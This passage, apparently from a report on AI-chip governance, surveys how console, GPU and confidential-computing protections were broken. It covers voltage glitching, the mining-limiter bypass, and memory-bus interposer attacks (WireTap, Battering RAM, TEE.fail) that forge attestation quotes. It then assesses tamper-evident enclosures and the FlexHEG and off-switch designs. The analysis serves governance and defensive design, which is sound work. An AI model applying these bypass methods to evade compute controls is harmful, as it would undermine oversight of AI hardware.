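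A break in a control does less lasting damage if the manufacturer can update the code, but only if owners install the updates. In *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*, Barr (2026) reports that in September 2026 hackers released a tool that gave free access to games on practically any PlayStation 5 running a wide range of software versions. Sony required an update for anyone who wanted online features. By 19 October a hacker had posted a video that appeared to show a way past that too. According to Parreno, the person who found the underlying flaws had reported them through a bounty programme, which declined to pay because somebody else had already reported them. The finder therefore announced a public release.

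A security researcher hacked the Switch 2 in October 2026 with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex helped to find the flaws and write the attack, and the researcher built an automated rig of two consoles with a mechanical switch to restart them, according to Hesse's *Nintendo Switch 2* (2026). The attack did not give full control of the operating system's core, and its effects disappeared whenever the console lost power. Nintendo withdrew the program the attack used to get in and issued an update on 10 November that apparently closed the hole, as Doolan reports in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (2026).

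### When the silicon itself gives way

Some attackers can defeat correct code by making it run incorrectly. A glitch is a brief disturbance to a chip's power or timing that causes it to skip or garble an instruction. The Xbox 360 had strong software protection, and Microsoft had fixed an early flaw in it within months. In 2011 hackers found that a precisely timed pulse could make the processor accept a program that should have failed its check, and they sold small add-on chips that sent the pulse automatically. Copied games already ran on the console in 2006, because it relied on its disc drive to recognise genuine discs and hackers had replaced the drive's firmware.

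In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, an American engineer who had once worked in pay-TV security, opened a certified Infineon security chip of a kind used in PCs, got past its protective wiring with fine needles, and read its secrets. This took about six months of specialist work. Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible and thought few users were at risk. That was a fair answer for PCs, because each further chip needed more laboratory work and held only its own owner's secrets, but it would be a poor one for a product line in which one chip's secret opened all the others.

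Microsoft designed the Xbox One to withstand attacks by its owners. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), a talk by one of its engineers, said that every earlier console had succumbed to piracy while the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had survived nearly six years. This was right about the Xbox One, but PlayStation 4 owners could already run copied games if they had skipped updates. According to *Hacking the Xbox One* (RE//verse, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk, the Xbox One protected its programs, operating system and firmware separately and changed keys between versions, so that breaking one version did not open later ones. Only the start-up code of its security processor was not protected in this way. That code contained about 19 kilobytes of instructions, random delays to disrupt an attacker's timing, and defences against glitches.

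The talk's speaker, Markus Gaasedelen, broke that code with two glitches in a single start-up. The first switched off memory protection, and the second diverted the processor to the attacker's instructions. Each glitch worked about one time in a hundred, so both worked about once in 10,000 attempts, after millions of runs to find the right settings, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. If a rig could restart the console once a second, a success would take under three hours on average, and every million tuning runs would take 12 days. No update can fix the flaw, but the attack works only on the original model, as TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes.

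The Xbox One's protections lasted twelve years. Good engineering deserves much of the credit, but motive probably mattered too. Steil argues that the first Xbox attracted Linux enthusiasts, amateur programmers and pirates because the same protections kept all of them out, whereas Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2 and Linux enthusiasts left it alone. From 2016 Microsoft let Xbox One owners switch their consoles into a mode that ran their own programs. The PlayStation 3 gives some support to this explanation, since Sony withdrew Linux from it in April 2010 and the signing flaw became public that December. The evidence is limited, though, because a hacker had already used Linux to get partway into the console before Sony withdrew it.

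### When the vendor opens the lock

Nvidia has run one large public trial of a chip that restricts its owner. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up its graphics cards in 2021, so the company launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. Nvidia said no one could remove the limit because the driver, the chip and its firmware authenticated one another. Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia published a test version of its driver containing internal development code that switched the limiter off.

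The limit on later cards lasted longer. Within months, miners adjusted their software to raise the cards' mining speed from roughly half to about 70% of the unrestricted rate, without breaking the cryptography. Thieves then broke into Nvidia's network, stole internal files and demanded that the company remove the limiter. The cards reached full speed in May 2022, a year after they went on sale. Ethereum stopped using graphics cards that September, which made the limit pointless.

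AI governance proposals that throttle particular kinds of computation would face the same problems. The limiter had to tell forbidden work from permitted work by its pattern, users could change that pattern, and Nvidia kept the files that attackers wanted on its own servers. Nvidia had much less at stake than a government would, and a mechanism built for a treaty would presumably get more careful release procedures. But Nvidia, which made the slip, would also have to build most of the governed chips.

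Vendors cannot always block old software that has a known flaw, as Microsoft found with the first Xbox. Hackers found a font flaw in the console's main menu, and Microsoft fixed it. When hackers reinstalled the old menu, Microsoft blocked that version. When they switched to a second program with the same flaw, Microsoft blocked that too. But a third program with the flaw was on game discs that customers already owned, and blocking it would have stopped those games from working. Rollback protection on AI chips has the same limit, because a manufacturer can refuse old firmware only if it is willing to break whatever still depends on it, which in a data centre might be a customer's whole cluster.

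### From consoles to AI chips

In these cases, owners with time and a motive usually defeated the controls, often for little money. Most of these attackers would fall into RAND's lower categories. Kuhn spent $300 and Huang not much more, although Huang also had an MIT laboratory and unusual skill. The companies whose controls they broke had strong commercial reasons to stop them.

The cases in the table are there because somebody broke them. Locks that nobody has opened get little attention, and including them would make the defenders' record look better. The Xbox Series X and S went on sale in November 2020, and Barr wrote in October 2026 that hackers were still not attacking them in force. Barr credits Microsoft's friendlier treatment of players, but the newer consoles also inherit the Xbox One's security design, according to TechSpot, and nobody can yet separate the two explanations. Intelligence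 agencies also do not publish their successes at breaking controls, which biases the table in the defenders' favor.

A control also needs to last only as long as it matters. The Xbox One's protection failed after Microsoft had moved on to newer machines, so the company lost little. Apart from partial workarounds, the mining limiter on Nvidia's later cards held for 12 of the 16 months before Ethereum stopped using mining. Export controls could benefit in the same way, since a smuggled chip loses value as faster ones arrive. A treaty that limits total computing power would benefit less, because old chips still add to the total and a verifier would have to trust their controls for as long as they ran.

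Console owners also need less reliability after tampering than AI developers do. A hobbyist wants one machine to work most of the time, while training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. Suppose tampering left each chip with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The hobbyist would lose one evening in a hundred, but a cluster of 1,000 chips would average ten failures a day and have a day without failures only about once in 23,000 days. I would call this a burden but not a barrier, because large training runs already save their progress and recover from several hardware faults a day.

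Withholding support gives vendors more leverage. Sony can withhold online play from a PlayStation 5 that lacks its latest update, and operators of AI chips similarly want new drivers, firmware fixes and replacement parts. A manufacturer that withheld these from chips with a failed or missing attestation would penalize owners who broke the control. This is less effective when owners can get the same help elsewhere. By 2025 small workshops in Shenzhen were already repairing Nvidia chips that the company could not legally sell or service in China, and customers can easily share copies of drivers.

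Inspection would add a harsher penalty than console makers had, since the worst they could do to most owners was ban a machine from their online services. Anderson and Kuhn found only two tamper-resistant packages designed to withstand an opponent with a large organisation's resources and unsupervised access. Both were sensors for arms-control treaties, and only one, a seismic sensor for monitoring nuclear tests, went into use. Its builders put it in a steel tube and set it in a drill hole filled with concrete, and inspectors could turn up without warning. The aim was to have a fair probability of detecting tampering, which is much easier than preventing it. Inspectors could similarly detect tampering with AI chips by comparing a random sample with the manufacturer's records, but only among chips whose location the verifier already knows.

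Other differences help the attacker. An AI chip at $30,000 costs dozens of times as much as a console, so its owner can afford laboratory work on each unit that would be too expensive for a seller of console modifications. Clusters also need to run reliably, which makes it harder to keep defences switched on. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smart cards with a sensor for suspiciously slow clock signals. Normal power-ups set it off so often that the cards' operating system stopped using it. A sensor that wrongly halted one AI chip in a thousand each week would interrupt a 10,000-chip cluster ten times a week, and the operator would soon ask for a way to turn it off.

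Steil's point about shared enemies also applies here. If one root of trust enforces export rules, limits cluster size and reports on workloads, then smugglers, foreign governments and law-abiding customers who dislike being monitored would all gain from breaking it. Customers who only wanted privacy might publish a flaw that a smuggler could use. Separate mechanisms would cost more, but each group would have to break the one it opposes.

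The largest difference is that the attacker may be a state, with far more resources than anyone who broke a console. A state can keep a flaw secret, so that the manufacturer never learns to fix it, and it can run the chips in a building that never connects to the internet or receives an update. In 1996, after reading a draft of Anderson and Kuhn's paper, a senior agency official confirmed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that designers can impose at most "cost and delay". Both sides have better tools now. States can also afford to destroy hardware. According to Anderson and Kuhn, the designers of locks for American nuclear weapons assume that a government which stole a shipment of bombs would sacrifice some of them to get one that worked. A government that destroyed 300 AI chips to learn how to remove the controls from the rest would lose $9 million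 of hardware, which is within the budget RAND gives to a single category 4 operation.

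## What does a trusted execution environment prove?

A manufacturer that wants to refuse support to tampered chips needs a way to detect them, and attestation is meant to provide it. On today's servers, attestation usually comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), the basis of confidential computing. Chipmakers built TEEs for cloud customers who don't want the operator to read their data. Governance proposals would use the same signed attestations against a different adversary, the company or state that owns the machine.

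### From power-on to a released key

Suppose an AI developer wants to run its model on a rented server with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia GPUs, without letting the operator copy the weights. The weights arrive encrypted, and the developer, who is the verifier here, will release the decryption key only to a machine that passes its checks. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and Intel (2026), in the documentation for its verification service, describe roughly this sequence:

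1. The GPUs start, and each one runs secure boot.
2. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts with a key that the operator's software never holds. The CPU hashes the software that the virtual machine starts with. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine agrees on a session key with each GPU's firmware, and the two sides encrypt what they send each other.
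4. The developer sends a nonce. The CPU replies with a quote, which contains the measurement, the processor's security version and the nonce, signed with a key that Intel has certified.
5. Each GPU sends a report with hashes of its firmware and settings, also tied to a nonce. It signs the report with a private key that Nvidia fused into the chip at the factory and that no software can read, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.
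6. Intel's service checks the quote and forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia's service, which compares the hashes with reference values for each release of firmware and driver.
7. If everything matches, the developer sends the decryption key to the virtual machine, and the GPUs can begin work.

The signatures in steps 4 and 5 help only if the verifier knows that the keys behind them belong to real chips. Certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder, provide this link. Intel and Nvidia each use a root key to sign certificates for a few intermediate keys, which sign certificates for individual chips. The verifier checks the signatures from the chip's certificate up to the root and confirms that the maker has not revoked any of the certificates.

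A GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine but not which computer it is in. The verifier has to infer that. The CPU's quote shows that the virtual machine is running trustworthy software, and this software collected the report from the GPU it is communicating with. Intel therefore says that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. The inference about which computer the GPU is in is easy to overlook, and it later turned out to be the weak point.

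### What the verifier has learned

After a machine in someone else's building passes attestation, the developer knows that a genuine Intel processor of a given security version loaded a specific piece of software. The developer also knows that eight genuine GPUs of a given model are running approved firmware with debugging switched off.

The developer cannot tell from an attestation whether the software is trustworthy. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's equivalent technology, explains that a back-doored program produces a valid attestation with the back-doored program's hash. Somebody has to read the code, decide that it is trustworthy, and build it in a way that gives the same hash every time. Any flaw they miss remains exploitable inside the TEE.

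A TEE also cannot stop its operator from shutting it down or ignoring a verifier's nonce. A cloud customer who got no answer would move to another provider, but a regulator has to decide how to treat a missing response. In Petrie's licence design, a chip stops working if it gets no fresh permission, and an attestation rule would need some similar penalty for not responding.

A failed attestation is also ambiguous. When a memory channel on an Nvidia GPU goes bad, Nvidia's repair process permanently disables that channel, which changes what the chip reports about itself. Nvidia warned customers that, with older drivers, repaired GPUs failed attestation even though nobody had tampered with them. A regulator that treated every failure as tampering would have wrongly accused their owners.

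Finally, nothing in the quote or the reports shows where the server is or who is standing beside it.

### Who uses it, and what it costs

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both rent out GPUs with confidential mode, so any company can build an AI service on them that sends attestations to its customers. Phala Network's dstack, a toolkit for running ordinary software inside confidential virtual machines, supports chatbots that do this. Intel's attestation service can check up to eight GPUs in one request. Nvidia's release notes also list confidential mode for the H20 and H800, which it designed for sale to China under earlier American export limits, so some of the chips that export officials worry about most can already attest.

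Confidential mode now slows running models only slightly when the software is well configured. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with confidential mode on and off. With it on, well-configured services produced about 1–3% less output, but unmodified software produced 30–40% less. Most of the gap came from the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU. In a simulated step of text generation, sending about 181 commands one by one made the step take 2.4 times as long in confidential mode, while sending them as a single bundle made it take only 4% longer. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but Nvidia's own tests on a later GPU found losses of 1% to 7.5%.

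Confidential mode slows training more, by 10–13% on eight GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the slowdown to encrypting the traffic between GPUs. This is a rough estimate of how much proposals to limit cluster size by encrypting those links would slow training. It may be too low for a leading training run, because the study did not measure traffic between servers. Nvidia's older H100 servers do not encrypt the links between GPUs, even in confidential mode.

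Attestation can also cover more than the software a machine starts with. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a developer prove how it made a model without showing the model or the data. Software in the confidential virtual machine hashes the inputs, the operation and the outputs, and the CPU signs those hashes as part of its quote. A developer could show, for example, that model C came from fine-tuning model A on dataset B.

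Training software reads huge datasets from disk in random order, so an ordinary hash would differ each time. PAL\*M hashes each record separately and combines the hashes so that order does not matter. Common operations ran less than 11% slower. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a program that checks protocols mathematically to confirm that a dishonest developer could not fake the evidence. The proof assumes an attacker who controls all the software on the host, and explicitly excludes one who puts a device on the memory bus.

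### Three attacks on the memory slots

The memory bus connects a processor to its memory modules, which plug into slots on the server's main board. The interposers in these attacks are small circuit boards that fit between a module and its slot and can record or alter the signals that pass between them. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an attacker could learn a protected program's secrets by watching which memory addresses it used. That kind of set-up reportedly cost about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs argued that such attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory.

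In the autumn of 2025 university researchers published three attacks that removed the cost argument.

| Attack | Researchers | Memory type | What the interposer did | Equipment cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR4 | Recorded encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 | Attestation key of an Intel server |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | DDR4 | Redirected memory accesses | Under €50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
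| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR5, the newer type | Recorded encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys of current Intel servers; a program's signing keys on AMD |

The WireTap attack on Intel SGX used second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers obtained the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Anyone who holds that key can pass for genuine Intel hardware.

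Battering RAM used a circuit board to make two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker could reach data through an unprotected address. The same team had shown a version of this attack in 2024. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but the new board got around them. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and suggests that maintenance staff in a data centre, or a government with access to the building, might carry it out.

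*TEE.fail* matters most for AI because its attack worked on the processors that confidential GPUs depend on. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update and that Intel's system rated "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign a quote for any software on any computer.

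They then presented the forged quote together with a genuine Nvidia report from a GPU in a different computer, and the combination passed verification. This let them run GPU work with no protection while customers saw a valid Nvidia attestation, which they demonstrated on two applications built with dstack, one of them a chatbot front end. They did not have to break Nvidia's cryptography, because the verifier relied on the forged quote as evidence that protected software had collected the report from a GPU in the same computer.

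Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all keep the same master key inside their TEEs. By extracting one machine's key, they could obtain the master key and read the whole network's confidential data. The first Xbox was also vulnerable because every console shared a secret key.

### Why encrypted memory gave the keys away

All three attacks exploited the deterministic encryption of data on the bus, without breaking the cipher. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data, so under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

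Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at some address. An observer sees one of two encrypted blocks there and, once they work out which one means "yes", can read the answer from then on. Most data has far too many possible values for this to work, but software that makes digital signatures often processes a secret number a few bits at a time, so each step has only a handful of possible values.

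The secret number is *k*, which Sony reused in its PlayStation 3 signatures. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can work out the private key. Intel's software chose a new *k* for each signature, but the memory traffic revealed it, and Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature to recover the key.

Battering RAM exploited the same property by replaying old encrypted data. If the encryption does not depend on when data was written, an old block put back at the same address decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is old.

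Intel's earlier design for consumer chips resisted these attacks because it changed the encryption at every write. But it covered at most 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to protect a terabyte on servers. Changing the encryption at every write requires storing a value that changes each time, such as a counter. An eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data would take up 128 gigabytes of each terabyte, and the processor would also have to fetch and check the counters. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update to existing processors can change the encryption.

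Nvidia did better on the link between CPU and GPU. It varies an input to the encryption with every message, so identical data never looks the same twice and a replayed message fails. One goal of Nvidia's design, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, is to stop interposers on memory from leaking data. But Nvidia leaves the protection of the server's main memory to the CPU makers, and two months after the white paper, TEE.fail showed that the CPU makers' encryption did not meet that goal.

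Attestation keys can also leak in other ways. Asad and colleagues recount that researchers chained firmware flaws to extract the secret behind attestation on the first AMD processors with the current technology, and could then forge those processors' reports. In March 2026 a researcher said he had extracted a "global wrapping key" from Gemini Lake, a line of low-cost Intel chips. Intel (2026) replied that the work relied on old, already mitigated flaws in badly configured machines and did not affect TDX, the technology used with confidential GPUs. An owner who wants to cheat could deliberately keep such a machine, so a verifier would have to refuse them.

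The GPU side has had less scrutiny. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's confidential mode, found that the system encrypts bulk data but not always the accompanying metadata, such as the records that organise the command queue. Nvidia's proprietary components also made the system hard to analyse, which is a drawback in a mechanism that a rival government might have to trust.

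### Out of scope for whom?

The CPU makers did not dispute the results. Intel maintained in its notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that such physical attacks are out of scope. For the same reason, AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Keysight (2025) points out that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

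Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a cloud customer. As Asad and colleagues explain, the design assumes that the company housing the server won't attack the hardware, but protects against the same company as the operator of its software. The two risks differ greatly in scale. A stolen administrator password or a flaw in the operator's software could expose thousands of machines to someone on another continent. An interposer requires a person at one particular server inside a guarded building, working for a company that would lose its customers if they found out. A TEE removes the larger risk and reduces performance by a few percent.

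In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) grants that the attacks need physical access but responds that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He has a point about the marketing, since companies have sold TEEs as protection from the cloud provider. A customer who fears a dishonest provider, or a government that can compel the provider to cooperate, gets much less protection than the advertising implied.

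The exclusion voids the TEE's guarantees when the machine's owner is the suspect. TEE.fail requires physical access and control of the operating system, and an owner has both from the day of delivery. At $30,000 each, the eight GPUs in a server cost $240,000, so the interposer equipment adds less than half a percent to the price of the first server, and the owner can reuse it on the next. Each stolen key identifies one CPU, so a verifier might notice if a hundred servers all used the same key. An owner could avoid this by extracting a key from every server, which would take perhaps an hour each. The attack is therefore a class break, even though somebody has to visit every machine.

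Inspecting the server afterwards would not help much, because once the owner has the key, they can remove the interposer and leave an ordinary server with a valid certificate. The owner could go on signing false quotes, including false answers to location checks, until somebody discovered the theft and the maker revoked the key.

A hospital that rents confidential GPUs from a large cloud company can reasonably rely on attestation. An AI developer that places its weights in a foreign partner's data centre takes a greater risk, because one forged quote would lead it to send the decryption key. An arms-control inspector who accepted quotes from a rival state's own servers would learn almost nothing, since that state could spend far more than $1,000 on forging them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the rules that governments might apply to running models. It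 rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that 15 already rest on commercial technology, but that none is adequate when a capable state runs the model.

### Vouching for the building

Nobody can repair the encryption in chips already sold, so the responses in 2026 have tried to establish who guards the machine. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation running a server should sign a certificate for the unique identity number of the server's CPU. A verifier then checks the quote as usual and confirms that the number in it matches the organisation's certificate. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home cannot pass it off as one from a bank's data centre, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the home server's number. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

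Intel now offers something similar for its own processors, and AMD can issue special signing keys to cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud alliance, which grew out of the blockchain projects that the attacks embarrassed, keeps a public register of which chips are in which buildings. Its members see the machines in person and vote on each addition.

All of these schemes rely on trust in the organisation that vouches for the chip, and Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can access that organisation's own machines. This suits a bank's customers, who already trust the bank. In governance, the chip's owner is the party under suspicion, so a certificate signed by the owner would prove only that the owner has the chip. The signature would have to come from somebody else, such as a cloud company that the verifier trusts or an inspector who has visited the site. Proof of Cloud comes closest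 to this.

Even an inspector's certificate goes out of date, because the owner could fit an interposer after the inspector registers the chip. The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the guards or tamper-responsive enclosure protecting the chip between visits.

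## Can a chip be built to resist or reveal tampering?

An inspector who certifies a server needs evidence at the next visit that nobody has opened it since. Over decades of protecting banks' cryptographic keys and monitoring nuclear material, engineers have settled on a set of techniques for this. They have much less experience using them on a chip that gives off as much heat as a small electric heater, in a building where technicians replace faulty parts every day.

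### How a device notices an intruder

The most common sensor is a mesh, a fine conducting track that winds back and forth through the wall of an enclosure. A small circuit continuously measures the track's electrical properties, which change when a drill or needle passes through the wall. One recent prototype monitors a mesh on ordinary circuit board with less than €10 of components, and it detected all the probing and soldering attacks in its tests.

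A mesh keeps people away from the wires inside, but it does nothing against an attacker who disturbs the chip from outside, for example with a voltage glitch. Designers therefore add sensors for voltage, lasers, radiation and sudden temperature changes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests spreading the sensors out and letting each one raise the alarm independently, so that an attacker cannot disable them all by attacking one circuit.

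Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and records how they reflect, since anything that enters changes the pattern. The original proposal assumed that attackers could not predict the effect of their tampering. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) drops that assumption, because a determined attacker could build a copy of the enclosure and practise on it. A server's cooling fans also complicate detection because their movement disturbs the signal.

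A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns tiny manufacturing differences in a piece of hardware into a secret key. The key is never stored in memory. Instead, a circuit measures the differences and computes the key each time it is needed. If the circuit measures the mesh in the enclosure wall, damaging the wall destroys the key, even with the power off, and the chip can no longer sign attestations or decrypt its data. This removes the need for a battery, but Petrie and Aarne see several drawbacks. Computing the key may take seconds, while some attacks need a response within milliseconds. A probe might also read the key as it passes through ordinary circuits during use. And to stop an owner from using a tampered chip, the key has to unlock something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. A single leaked copy of that firmware would then let owners run any tampered chip of the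 same design.

Seals are much simpler and only show that somebody opened a door or a case. Attackers reportedly defeated some of the seals that Cold War inspectors used. Petrie and Aarne still doubt that anyone could defeat the seals protecting a large share of a data centre's chips without being caught, especially if inspectors combine seals with the cameras that most data centres already have.

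### What the device does next

How a tamper-responsive device should act depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants data, the device should erase its keys. It should also send a regular "all OK" signal, so that someone investigates if the signal stops.

Erasing keys does not help if the attacker is the owner and wants an unrestricted chip. The device then has to destroy the chip before the intruder reaches the control logic. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this: a stored electrical charge that burns out critical circuits, microscopic fuses throughout the chip that change permanently, or a reactive material on its surface. Only a chip designer could add the fuses, but others could add a stored-charge mechanism to existing hardware. A talk at the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference presented tests of GPU self-destruction using commercially available products,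 for use with a tamper sensor.

If chips destroy themselves when they detect tampering, false alarms are expensive. If one chip in a thousand destroyed itself by mistake each year, the owner of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would lose $3 million a year.

Enclosures that erase their keys have a good record in one niche, hardware for guarding cryptographic keys. In early 2025, four such devices, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines, held the top rating under the US standard for these products, and nobody had publicly broken them. Researchers at Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM model in 2001, but they did it by exploiting a flaw in the commands its software accepted, without opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they could not estimate the cost per device.

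### Heat, cables and repairs

Devices that guard cryptographic keys run cool and rarely need a technician, but a recent Nvidia chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an enclosure for such a chip has to let the heat out without weakening its boundary, and that nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on high-performance AI chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the fast cables between chips also have to pass through the enclosure.

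A protective wall between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A wall outside the cooler could let air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, or it could enclose a closed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second liquid at the boundary.

The designer also has to choose how much to enclose. Enclosing only the chip leaves the rest of the server exposed, which is where KU Leuven's €50 interposer attack took place. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they depend less on the details of each chip, and the largest possible one would surround the whole data centre. But more parts fail inside a larger enclosure, and each repair requires opening it.

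Meta's training of its Llama 3 model gives a rough idea of how often hardware fails. The run used 16,000 chips for 54 days and suffered 466 interruptions, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. That makes at most about 360 hardware faults, or one per chip every six and a half years. An enclosure around an eight-chip server would contain a fault about every ten months, and one around a 72-chip rack about every 33 days. Many faults clear after a restart, but if even one in ten needed a technician, someone would open each rack about once a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a rack can keep working after a few fail. This suits Nvidia's racks, where every chip connects through central switches, better than Google's layout, where a failed chip leaves a hole in a grid.

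### Three designs for a governed chip

| Design | Opponent | Not yet built | Stated cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security module (2024) | Varies by setting, from a mostly cooperative owner to an openly hostile one | Tamper protection strong enough for hostile owners | 18 months to 4 years of work by leading chip firms |
| FlexHEG (2025) | A company or state cheating in secret; in the hardest case, a state defying a treaty openly | Enclosure, trusted processor, workload records, automatic checks | $10–100 million; 2–4 years if it fits existing hardware easily |
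| Embedded off-switches (2025) | A secret $1 billion project outside government; in the harder case, a state | The security blocks, which need a new chip design | About 0.5% of chip area |

In January 2024, CNAS proposed putting a security module, a hardened component, on every data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was current and, where the rules require one, its operating licence was valid. CNAS wanted to introduce it in stages. Exporters would first add licences through firmware, then chipmakers would make the chips tamper-evident, and later generations would approach full tamper-proofing, making inspections less important. CNAS also wanted a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips. The design's weakest point is its reliance on a single module, because an owner who defeats it gains control of the whole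 chip.

A July 2024 memo on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website described flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea for a British government research funder. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much smaller chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check them against a rule and sign a statement that the owner had complied. Its design would be public so that rival governments could look for backdoors. It could accept new rules only if, say, five of seven named governments had signed them.

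Counting the operations behind a trained model shows what the guarantee processor would do, and why a simple meter would fail:

1. Chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B.
2. Chip B does 1,000 more and sends the result back.
3. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000.
4. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that has contributed, and sends the whole list along with the data.
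5. The receiver keeps the higher figure for each entry. A's list now reads 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B.

A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is very little next to the data that chips normally exchange.

For hardware already on sale, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which carries traffic between servers and which data-centre operators can replace. They estimate that encrypting Nvidia's fast links between chips would take about 3% of a chip's computing power. Asad and Grunseid later measured a training slowdown several times higher. Petrie and Aarne had hoped owners would accept a cost increase of 1–2%, or 5% where a regulation required it.

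The security of the enclosure is the weakest assumption, and the development plan gives it the least effort. Petrie and Aarne allow it 2–10 person-years, out of roughly 50–90 for the whole system, which would be enough to adapt existing tamper-evident methods. They leave an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state to a separate project, perhaps one run by governments with classified knowledge. Under a treaty, the states being inspected may also help design the device and could add weaknesses that are hard to find.

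Petrie's embedded off-switches don't use an enclosure. Thousands of security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls a small but necessary part of its work, such as addition or routing data left or right. Each block issues its own nonce, needs its own licence and has its own allowance of operations. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its part and the chip's results become wrong. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only half a percent of an Nvidia H100. In the main version, the blocks hold only the regulator's public key, so there are no secrets for the owner to extract.

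This redundancy is powerful against attacks that must work on every block. An owner who could glitch any one block with 99% reliability would have about a one in 500 million chance of getting past 2,000 blocks in a single attempt. The owner could instead attack the blocks one by one, but would have to start again whenever the chip lost power, because that resets every block's allowance to zero.

The same redundancy does not protect against a flaw that every block shares, since 10,000 copies of a faulty circuit all fail in the same way. This is one reason Petrie recommends a mix of checks. One kind of block would use no cryptography. It would share 10,000 secret bits with the regulator, and each licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences over five years, the owner would have seen at most 5,000 bits. For a new licence, the owner would know about 25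 of the 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which could take up to 2<sup>25</sup>, or 34 million, tries. At one try a second, that takes about a year.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once designers add defences against glitches and attackers who measure power use. Chipmakers also sell chips with faulty sections switched off, so a partly unlocked chip might still be worth having. Petrie proposes checking the layout to make sure every path through the chip crosses several blocks. The weakest assumption is still that the regulator can keep its signing keys secret.

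### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 governance mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It grades each by its most advanced publicly documented version.

| Grade | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection |
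| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but has no working prototype | FlexHEG, off-switches, on-chip counting of operations |
| Speculative | Has no clear route to a working version | Training runs that start only with several governments' signatures |

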